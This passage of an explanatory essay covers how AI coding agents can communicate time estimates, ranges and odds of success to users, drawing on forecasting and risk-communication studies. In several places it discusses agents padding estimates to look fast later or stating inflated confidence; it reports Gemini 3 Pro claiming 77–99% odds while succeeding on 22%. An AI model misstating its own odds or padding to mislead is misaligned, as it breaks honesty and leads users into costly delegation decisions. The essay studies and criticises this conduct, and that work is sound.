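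The effect may be small, however. Chicago Booth describes experiments with online jigsaw puzzles in which people with longer deadlines took only slightly longer to finish. The deadlines had a larger effect on participants acting as managers, who expected the work to take much longer and thought the task was bigger. Most of them then chose an expensive flat-fee contract for workers with more time. By analogy, a padded estimate might lead the developer to think her login bug is a bigger job than it is and accept a larger code change than it needs.

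An agent might also stretch its work to fill the time it has announced. The harness can avoid this by calculating the padding itself and showing the padded estimate only to the user. A user who hears "56 minutes" will probably fill the time too, by starting something that takes an hour, so a fix that is ready after 20 minutes will go unused for another 40.

### When padding misleads

Cranky Flier's *Airline Schedule Padding Isn’t Cheating* (2010) defends padding as a balance between efficient operations and satisfied customers. A critic quoted in Taylor's *Airlines are Padding Flight Schedules to Improve On-Time Statistics* says that airlines are "gaming the system to fool you". Padding does help passengers with connecting flights by giving them an arrival time that the airline usually meets, but it can also mislead passengers who take a rising on-time rate as a sign of faster travel.

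Whether an agent's padding is honest depends on what it leads the user to believe. "Nine times in ten, I finish within 56 minutes" is calibrated if the agent's log supports it, and the developer can tell from the wording that most runs will be shorter. If the agent says "It will take 56 minutes," she'll probably think it expects to take that long. If it expects about 20 minutes and says 56 to look fast later, it is trying to mislead her, and the forecast fails Murphy's test of matching what the forecaster believes.

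The hospital's patients were more satisfied, which could justify a harmless exaggeration. But the hospital had its own reason to want higher ratings, because part of its payment from Medicare, the US public insurance programme, depends on them. An agent's user also relies on the estimate more than a patient does, since she may use it to decide whether to delegate the task at all.

An agent can test its padding by asking whether it would still help if the user knew about it. The developer who loses three times as much from lateness would still choose to come back after 34 minutes if the agent explained the figure. Padding meant to surprise the user with an early finish would fail the test, because the explanation would spoil the surprise. The agent can pass by disclosing the padding in a sentence such as "I'll probably need about 20 minutes, but allow 34 if being late would be a problem."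 The developer's colleague, whose customers are locked out, can then ignore the second number and check back early.

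## How wide should a time range be, and how do people read one?

Instead of one padded number, an agent can give a range. For the login bug, a range that covers 80% of runs would be 7 to 56 minutes, which is so wide that it seems uninformative. A range of 15 to 25 minutes sounds like an expert's estimate, but only about 25% of runs would finish within it. People often prefer narrow ranges, even when they know the range turned out to be wrong.

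### Being right and being useful

Widening a range makes it more likely to contain the answer but less informative. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates by preference and found that the rankings fitted a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) gives an example from that work. People were told that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and compared two estimates of that number, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Although only the wider range contained the correct number, 90% preferred the narrower one.

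In Yaniv and Foster's model, people judge an error relative to the precision the forecaster claimed. If the true value is 159, the estimates "120 to 140" and "130 to 132" miss by about the same distance, measured from the middle of each range. But that distance is about 1.5 times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second, so the second miss should look much worse.

In one experiment from Yaniv and Foster's 1997 paper, 43 students answered 42 general knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but only 43% of the ranges contained the answer. The median student's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to contain 95% of the answers. At that width, a guess of 200 to 260 million for the US population would become zero to 740 million. Yaniv and Foster argue that people avoid such ranges because listeners find them worthless. Listeners can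 also tell immediately whether an estimate is informative, but they learn only later whether it was accurate.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found similar behaviour when people answered questions they knew little about. They often gave answers too precise to be confident in, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They could avoid this by answering "don't know" when that option was available. An agent without a log of similar runs could likewise tell the user it doesn't know how long the task will take.

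### Scoring a range

Rewarding a forecaster for coverage alone doesn't solve the problem. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that someone paid to get nine ranges in ten right could make nine of them run from zero to infinity. The interval score prevents this by counting width as well as misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it as

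(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

where l and u are the ends of the range and α is the share of outcomes it should miss. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each minute outside the range costs as much as ten minutes of width. The score equals ten times the combined pinball loss of the two ends, treated as the 10% and 90% quantiles, and it is a proper scoring rule too.

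The table shows the scores for three possible answers about the login bug, each treated as an 80% range. The last row shows each answer's average score over all the run times in the worked example.

| Actual run time (minutes) | "15 to 25 minutes" | "7 to 56 minutes" | "1 minute to 3 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 69 | 179 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 179 |
| 26 | 20 | 49 | 179 |
| 40 | 160 | 49 | 179 |
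| 80 | 560 | 289 | 179 |
| **Average over all runs** | **125** | **82** | **181** |

The narrow range scores better than the honest one on about 45% of runs, so the developer could easily prefer it after a single job. Over many jobs, it scores worse on average because it incurs large penalties on long runs. The three-hour range contains nearly every run but has the worst average score because it is so wide.

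How much a miss should count depends on the probability attached to the range. Nobody gave the people in the United Nations example a probability. If both estimates were 80% ranges, "140 to 150" would score 100 and "50 to 300" would score 250. Lower scores are better, so most people's choice of the narrow range would be reasonable. If both were 95% ranges, the narrow one would score 370 and the wide one 250, so the wide one would be better. An agent can honestly say "15 to 25 minutes" if it adds that only a quarter of runs end within that range.

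### Ranges in software projects

Software professionals also give ranges that are much too narrow. In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken examined more than 100 projects at six organisations, but only three had records that let them compare the ranges for individual activities with the actual effort. The professionals had given minimum and maximum values that they thought the effort was very unlikely to fall outside, without naming a probability. Their ranges contained the actual effort for 21%, 33% and 44% of activities. In 13 student projects, the ranges were supposed to contain the actual effort 90% of the time, but on average they did so 62% of the time. The students may have done better because their course had taught them about overconfidence, or because nobody expected them to be precise.

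In a second study, 20 professionals gave 90% ranges for a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. Only two of the ranges contained that figure. A single project isn't enough to establish how often someone's ranges are right, since bad luck on that project could make everyone's ranges wrong. But the project leader recalled no exceptional problems, and half of the professionals gave a maximum below 1,200 hours.

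The ranges are narrow partly because people pay little attention to the probability they are asked for. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to estimate the same programming task with a range they were 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% sure would contain the actual effort, depending on the group. The typical width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If the 50% ranges were right and effort followed a bell curve, the 99% ranges should have been almost four times as wide. Jørgensen's *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* reports that professionals tend to ignore the stated probability too.

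Reversing the question may work better. The forecaster starts with a fixed range, such as half to double the estimate, and states the chance that the outcome will fall inside it. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which this removed the overconfidence. For the login bug, the range would be 10 to 40 minutes and the correct answer would be about 61%. The experiment didn't test AI agents, but a harness could easily ask an agent both questions and compare the answers with its log.

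A narrow range doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is good. Yaniv and Foster found that wider ranges went with larger errors, and suggested reading a range's width as a hint about the likely size of the error. Jørgensen and colleagues object that large quantities tend to have both wide ranges and large errors. When they measured width and error relative to the size of the task, they found no clear connection.

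### What managers reward

Forecasters may also have good reason to expect criticism for giving an honestly wide range. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that a very wide range would be "interpreted as a total lack of competence". To test this, the researchers asked 37 software professionals to imagine managing two developers who had estimated the same five tasks. Both developers claimed 90% confidence and gave the same most likely values, but one gave narrow ranges and the other wide ones. The professionals could also see the actual effort, which fell inside three of the narrow ranges and four of the wide ones.

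Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought that developer knew more about how to do the work. This preference is harder to defend than the one in the United Nations example, because here the ranges came with a probability. When scored as 90% ranges, the narrow ones total 118.5 and the wide ones total 79.

In a second comparison, the two developers gave identical ranges, three of which contained the result. One claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%, which matched how often the ranges were right. This time 15 professionals preferred the overconfident developer and 14 the accurate one. Admitting a low probability therefore seems to put people off less than giving a wide range. Users might prefer an agent that says "10 to 40 minutes, but I'm only 61% sure" to one that gives its 80% range, although both describe the same forecast.

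### Right inside, wrong outside

Once people know the outcome, they judge a range mainly by whether the outcome fell inside it. In an experiment in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), one geologist predicted that lava would flow 25 to 35 km and another predicted 5 to 55 km. Before they knew the outcome, 88% of participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist had the more advanced model. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed 45, 55 or 65 km, depending on their group. They rated the wide forecast as about equally correct at 45 km and at 55 km, its upper limit, and as much less correct at 65 km. They rated the narrow forecast as less correct than the wide one at all three distances.

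A second experiment added probabilities. One geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would reach 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2 to 9 km. These forecasts are compatible, since a 50% range should miss half the time. When the flood fell outside the narrow range but inside the wide one, participants still rated the wide forecast 6.1 out of 7 for correctness and the narrow one 3.2. The probabilities did change which geologist seemed more certain, with 87% of participants now choosing the one who gave the wide range.

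An agent that gives 80% ranges should therefore expect users to consider about one forecast in five wrong, even if it is perfectly calibrated. A 50% range for the login bug, 12 to 34 minutes, is less than half as wide as the 80% range, but half of those forecasts would look wrong. Teigen and colleagues asked whether forecasts were correct, while Jørgensen and colleagues asked which developer people preferred, so people may accept that a wide range was right and still want the narrow one next time.

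### What the ends of a range suggest

Whether a wide range makes the speaker seem ignorant or honest depends partly on what the listener thinks is knowable. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) reports that a wide range for something that varies, such as the price of a flight, can suggest that the speaker knows the subject well, while a wide range for something fixed, such as the distance to the destination, suggests ignorance. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, by Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, found that people thought wide ranges for global warming conveyed more uncertainty, but most also judged them more certain to be correct.

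An agent with a log of similar fixes could therefore attribute the width of the range to the work itself, for example by saying "similar fixes have taken between 7 and 56 minutes." Teigen also cites a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain."

In a range with only one end, "at least" and "more than" suggest that the quantity is large, while "at most" and "less than" suggest that it is small. Listeners also expect the true value to be fairly close to the number they hear, because a speaker who expected something much larger would have named a larger minimum. In the worked example, "at least 7 minutes" is true of 90% of runs, but it could lead the developer to expect eight or nine minutes when the median is 20. "Less than an hour" is true of about 91% of runs, but it could make the job sound quick when she needs the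 result in half an hour.

"Up to an hour" and "this can take an hour" both give the top of the range but not how unlikely it is. Teigen describes experiments in which people saw that batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, then completed a sentence about how long a battery "can" last. They tended to choose 3.5 hours, even when only 5–10% of the batteries had lasted that long. When the sentence used "will" instead, they chose 1.5 hours.

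When given both ends of a range, people often assume that every value in it is equally likely. Someone who reads "7 to 56 minutes" this way will think the run has an even chance of lasting more than about 31 minutes, but the real chance is 29%. Adding the median of 20 minutes corrects this.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* that people consider estimates in finer units more precise and have more confidence in them. "56 minutes" may therefore sound more precise than any agent's forecast is. "Five minutes to an hour" is easier to remember and would contain about 87% of runs.

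### Three formats an agent could use

Researchers have tested something close to each of the formats below, but with sports results, buses and frost rather than an agent's run times.

| Format | Example for the login bug | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, with a range and its probability | "Probably about 20 minutes, with an 80% chance of between 7 and 56" | Forecasts of sports results |
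| Median and a late bound | "Half of runs like this finish within 20 minutes, and nine in ten within 56" | Bus times with an early bound |
| Chance of meeting the user's deadline | "There's an 87% chance I'll finish before your call in 50 minutes" | Chance of frost in the salting task |

The most direct evidence is for giving a best guess with a range. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 people, who mostly predicted sports results and earned money for accuracy. After making their own predictions, participants saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, either as a single number or with a range around it. In 11 of the studies, people relied on the forecast more when it included the range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Whether the range was 75% or 95% made no difference.

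These results suggest that giving a range needn't make an agent less persuasive, but the studies measured whether people followed the advice, not whether they planned well. The ranges were also fairly narrow. In one example, the range was 30 to 60 points, so the top was twice the bottom. The top of the developer's range is eight times the bottom, and she might react to it as the imagined managers did.

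A late bound leaves out the 7-minute figure, which the developer doesn't need if she only wants to know when she can count on the result. It should also look wrong less often, because one run in ten takes longer than 56 minutes, while one in five falls outside the 80% range. The colleague whose customers are locked out would still want the early figure, though. The bus experiment tested a most likely time with an early bound instead of a late one. Its results were mixed for different probabilities, so it's risky to assume that a 90% late bound would work. Teigen notes that researchers don't know whether people trust one-sided estimates more or less than complete ranges.

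The chance of meeting the deadline answers the developer's question directly, and she can't mistake it for ignorance as she might a wide range. In the salting task, people made better decisions when they knew the chance of the event that mattered. But the agent has to know about the call, and the 87% doesn't help if the customer moves the call half an hour earlier. A median and a late bound would at least let her see that the task had about a 50% chance of finishing before a call in 20 minutes.

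## How should the odds of success be put, and do users act on them?

If an agent tells a developer it has "a 70% chance of success," she has to guess what success means, and research on weather forecasts suggests that people often guess wrong. "An 87% chance I'll finish before your call" is clearer because she can check the outcome on a clock.

### What the percentage refers to

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days that follow conditions like today's. The other choices were that it will rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was 30% of the time.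 A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. Growing up with such forecasts helped only slightly. University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes Joslyn, of the road-salting experiments, describing the same mistakes about time and region.

Both mistakes turn a possibility into a certainty, because rain for 30% of the day means that it will rain. A user could similarly take "a 70% chance of success" to mean that the agent will finish 70% of the job, though this is a guess, since the survey asked only about rain. She would then plan to do the last 30% herself, but a failed run may leave her with nothing she can use.

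Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misread percentages that come without a reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist switched to saying that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, which seemed to make patients less anxious. An agent could likewise say "about seven in ten fixes like this one pass your tests".

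Misreading a percentage doesn't always change what people do. The survey also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella. The average answer was 56% among those who chose the meteorologists' meaning, 54% among those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to region.

### What counts as success

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, suggest first deciding what one is uncertain about. Even an estimate of India's tiger population needs a definition of a tiger. For the login bug, "success" could mean at least three things. The chances in this table are illustrative.

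| Meaning of success | When the answer is known | Possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| The project's tests pass | When the run ends | 80% |
| The developer accepts the change | After she reviews it | 70% |
| The change needs no repair for a month | A month later | 60% |

The harness can record test results automatically, so its success rates will usually refer to tests. The developer probably cares more about whether the repair works, and she may not notice the difference. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. The hidden tests in FeatureArc showed that this assumption is risky. An agent could therefore give accurate odds that the tests will pass and still lead her to release a broken login page. The wording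 "an 80% chance that the existing tests pass" is longer than "80% likely to work", but it lets her see what she still has to check.

### Words and numbers

An agent could say that a fix is "likely" to work instead of giving a percentage. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people understand such words, using a standard from the US intelligence agencies that defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%. The 924 participants read eight statements from intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each statement's writer had in mind.

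Wintle and colleagues measured how much each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| How people could see the definition | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
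| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people who had the link or the mouse-over note ever used it, so defining "likely" on an agent's help page would achieve little. Numbers reduce the confusion but don't remove it. Even when the range was printed beside the phrase, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

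People's best estimates varied more for negative phrases, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Phrases with the same meaning can also lead people to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same probability. An agent could influence a user's choice through its wording without saying anything false.

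Small changes in a language model's wording also affect how much people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many opening phrases and found that people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, a difference few speakers would intend.

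Some intelligence analysts resist giving odds as numbers because they fear that a percentage looks more scientific than it is. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, from 2004 to 2011, put numbers after its verbal expressions of probability. Staff objected at first but got used to it. An agent can also add a number to its wording, as in "this will probably work (about 70%)".

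### What people believe when a model sounds sure

Users also judge a model's reliability by how it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 people and three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. In the first experiment, people read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high and barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The probability that each model internally gave its answer separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

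The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence in the models. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect higher accuracy.

In the second experiment, the explanations gave the model's confidence as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's estimates rose with it. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that describes its plan for the login bug at length may therefore seem more likely to succeed than one that gives the same odds in a sentence.

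Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People's own answers didn't improve, though, because most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. The developer is in a better position because she can fix the bug herself if she learns that the agent will probably fail.

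Better wording can't help her if the agent's estimate of its odds is poor. Before starting work, the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted their successes about as poorly as these people judged the answers.

A more recent experiment used confidence scores that a model could show today. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw the answers with no indication of uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

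| What people saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|
| One score for the answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of outside sources |
| Shading on words | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. That isn't surprising, because the researchers chose not to select for good scores, and models often state high confidence in wrong answers. The result for individual steps is still a reason for caution, because a developer who sees separate odds for finding the bug, changing the code and running the tests may feel that someone has already checked the work.

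Villavicencio and colleagues also cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. The personal phrase seems more likely to make a user check the agent's answer, though the impersonal one may protect the agent's reputation, as it did for the manager in Teigen's example.

A model's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions, though perhaps only slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

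### Trust after confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study what happens when users learn that a confident model was wrong, which the experiments so far didn't test. People saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence. For each one, they bet up to 10 cents on whether it was right, then learned the result. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know the answers.

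One group saw an AI whose confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were right. A second group saw the same kind of AI, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had a stated confidence of 70% or more. Afterwards, the second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and made the right bet 78% of the time, compared with 89%. For a third group, answers 11 to 15 were right but had a stated confidence of 40% or less, which reduced bets by much less.

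However, underconfidence from the AI reduced people's earnings almost as much as overconfidence. After the 15th answer, people earned 5.2 cents per question if the AI's confidence had always been a good guide, 4.0 if it had been confidently wrong and 4.2 if it had been right but unsure. An agent that deliberately understates its odds of success may therefore lead users to worse decisions, even if it keeps their trust.

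Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes the AI made. One mistake had no clear effect on bets. After nine, people at first made the right bet only 72% of the time. This recovered to 84% in the last 20 questions, but they still bet about a cent less than people who had seen no such mistakes.

The simulated AI's confidence was a far better guide to whether it was right than a real agent's is. Apart from the planted mistakes, answers with a confidence above 55% were always right and those below 45% were always wrong, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96. A real agent's users may never build up that much trust, and they may see confident mistakes much more often. An agent that succeeds on 22% of tasks and states 99% confidence for nearly all of them, as Gemini 3 Pro did before starting work, has a 29% chance of failing all of any five tasks in a row.

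### Do people delegate according to the odds?

Few experiments have tested whether people use an agent's odds of success when they decide what to delegate. The nearest evidence comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Over 30 rounds, 240 people chose whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People saw the correct answer after every round.

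People delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, and less when they were more confident in their own ability. Correcting a user's beliefs about an agent's accuracy should therefore change what she delegates, if she accepts the correction.

People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. Suppose the developer thinks an agent succeeds 77% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past tasks. After one failure, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 70%, but at half the rate it would fall only to about 73%. (The user in *The Confidence Game* (2026), an experiment on agents that may inflate their odds, follows Bayes' rule exactly.)

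Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. If people thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task, they expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. Users may therefore trust an agent too much with the login bug if it has just written a good help page. Stating separate odds for each task could correct this, but the AI in the experiment never stated any.

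In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) used a working agent instead of scripts. They gave 73 students 16 small tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Fifty of the students could ask an AI assistant to do the work. The researchers expected these students to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no significant difference in use between reading, creating, changing and deleting records. About half of the variation in use came from differences between people. Some hardly used the assistant even after being told to rely on it as much as possible.

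This suggests that habit may matter more than anything an agent reports about a particular task. But the students saw no odds of success, and they had little to gain from choosing carefully because the jobs took less than a minute on average. Dizon and colleagues also measured use by counting messages, so they couldn't tell whether students worded risky requests more carefully or checked the results.

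Other studies of real agents are smaller or address different questions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied trust and control among 20 people using OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails and run commands. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested an interface that splits a question into parts and shows the AI's confidence in each. When its confidence in a part is low, the person has to contribute an answer before continuing. A coding agent could similarly require the developer's review wherever its confidence is low, rather than rely on her noticing a percentage.

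None of these experiments showed people an agent's odds for a whole job and then measured whether they delegated the right ones.

### What a wrong figure costs

Simple arithmetic can at least show when the odds should change a decision. Suppose a task would take the developer 60 minutes. If she delegates it, she spends 15 minutes checking the result, and the check reveals any failure. If the agent has failed, she then does the whole task herself. With a success probability p, delegating costs her on average

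15 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

If checking the agent's work takes a user 15 minutes and doing the task herself takes 60, delegating saves her time on average when the chance of success is above 15/60, or 25%. In general, delegating saves time when the chance of success is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task would take her. This assumes she does other work while she waits. The 15 minutes include any time she spends writing the request.

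Kaddour and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro gave its finished patches an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% succeeded. If the user is told 77%, she expects to spend about 29 minutes and delegates. At the true rate of 22%, she will spend about 62 minutes on average, slightly more than if she had done the task herself. Before starting work, Gemini put the chance at 99%, which would lead her to expect to spend less than 16 minutes.

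The bad decision wastes only two minutes here, because a 15-minute check limits the lost time. The bigger problem is the developer's schedule, since she has set aside half an hour for a task that takes an hour.

Failures waste more time if she misses some of them. Suppose her check catches only half, and each one she misses takes four hours to repair. The average time lost to a failure is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 240 = 150 minutes, instead of 60.

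| | Check catches every failure | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation pays above | 25% | 70% |
| Average cost at the stated 77% | 29 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average cost at the true 22% | 62 minutes | 132 minutes |

In the last column, the stated odds still favour delegating, but delegating now takes her an extra 72 minutes. A developer who treats passing tests as proof that the code is correct could easily be in this position.

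If the agent gave a calibrated 22% for every task instead of 77%, she would avoid these losses, but she would also delegate nothing. Suppose its chance of success is 70% on one task in five and 10% on the rest, which averages 22%. If its odds showed her which tasks were easier, and her checks caught every failure, she would delegate only those tasks and save 27 minutes on each.

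## How should a forecast change while the agent works?

If the agent forecasts 20 minutes for the login bug and is still working after 20 minutes, it needs a new forecast. The run will probably take about 14 more minutes, but subtracting the elapsed time from the first forecast leaves zero, so the developer would expect the result at any moment. If the run is still going after an hour, it will probably need more than another 14 minutes.

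### How much time is left

Let T be the total run time. Once a run has lasted t minutes, the chance that it lasts more than another s minutes is

P(T > t + s | T > t) = P(T > t + s) / P(T > t)

The median time remaining is the value of s that makes this equal to one half. After 20 minutes, half of all runs are still going. Half of those, or a quarter of all runs, last beyond the 75% quantile of 34 minutes, so the median time remaining is 14 minutes. After 40 minutes, 19% of runs are still going, and half of those last beyond 57 minutes, which leaves 17. After an hour, 8.5% are still going, and half of those last beyond 79 minutes, which leaves 19.

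The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent will have a working fix before a customer call 50 minutes after the task starts. It assumes a 70% chance of success and that successful and failed runs take equally long.

| Minutes worked | First estimate minus elapsed time | Median time remaining | 90% bound on time remaining | Working fix before the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 56 | 61% |
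| 10 | 10 | 14 | 51 | 59% |
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 55 | 52% |
| 40 | −20 | 17 | 65 | 24% |
| 60 | −40 | 19 | 75 | Too late |

The time remaining grows because a long run is evidence of a hard task, but this growth depends on how run times are distributed. If they followed a bell curve with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, the median time remaining would shrink from about 3 minutes after 20 minutes of work to about 1 minute after 30. With the larger forecast errors found in AgentTime, a spread of about 1.25 on the log scale, the median time remaining after 20 minutes of work would be 26 minutes.

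The harness can also calculate the time remaining from its log, without assuming any distribution. In the log of 19 bug fixes, nine runs took longer than 20 minutes. Their median was 35 minutes, so a run still going at 20 minutes has a median of 15 minutes left. Three runs took longer than 40 minutes, with a median of 58, so a run still going at 40 minutes has a median of 18 left. Only one took longer than an hour, so the log is little help after that.

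Elapsed time can also change the chance of success. Suppose again that successful runs take a median of 17 minutes and failed ones 30. The chance of success then falls from 70% at the start to 59% after 20 minutes, 48% after 40 and 41% after an hour, even if the agent has learned nothing else. If an agent's failed runs are usually shorter than its successful ones, the chance would rise instead.

The agent often knows things about the remaining work that a forecast based on elapsed time alone would miss. If it has changed the code and just started the login page's six-minute test suite, the run will end in about six minutes if the tests pass. If they fail, the agent will need time to fix the problem and at least six more minutes to rerun the tests.

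### Forecasts at every turn

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents revise their forecasts, mostly for tokens rather than minutes. The researchers recorded five models working on four kinds of task, then replayed each run to the model that produced it, one turn at a time. (A turn is one action by the model and the response to it.) After each turn except the last, the model saw how much it had used so far. It then gave a range for how much more it would need, or declared that it could no longer finish within the budget.

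Three of the tasks had token budgets: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Search-R1, which requires searching for answers to questions; and SWE-bench, which requires fixing bugs. In the fourth, Warehouse, the model ran a simulated electronics business with limits on time, spending and storage space. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true amount in successful runs.

| | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
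|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

These figures measure calibration only approximately, because the models were asked for the tightest range that would contain the true amount, with no probability specified. But in all 20 combinations of model and task, misses were more often underestimates of what the model still needed than overestimates. Within a task, weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

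Later forecasts weren't reliably better than early ones. On Sokoban puzzles, Gemini's judgement of whether it could finish was much better over the whole run than at the first turn, while Qwen's judgement on SWE-bench got worse. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at forecasting.

For Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that assumes resource use will continue at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted their use of storage space better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule often predicted spending just as well. A coding agent can't apply this rule directly because a bug fix, unlike Warehouse, has no fixed number of turns.

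### Training and its limits

Training improved one model's forecasts, but its ranges still often missed the true amount. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on Sokoban puzzles with one box, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. Its ranges contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. Its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on the examples alone. Half of the test cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%. The 25.5% starting score may therefore reflect badly formatted answers as well as poor judgement.

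The model's ranges can contain the true amount more than 47% of the time. With the same training method, they did so 57% of the time on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse. Examples with very wide ranges also raised the figure above 90% on Sokoban, but the middle of the range was then typically off by 170%.

The reward itself favoured narrow ranges. When the task was still possible, a range from L to H that contained the true amount r earned

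1.8 × (1 − (H − L)/r)

or nothing if this was negative. A range that missed also earned nothing. For the login bug, the 80% range of 7 to 56 minutes would earn nothing on nearly every run, because it is usually wider than the run is long. The best average reward would come from a range close to "15 to 25 minutes", which contains only a quarter of runs. The interval score doesn't have this fault, so training with it might produce better coverage.

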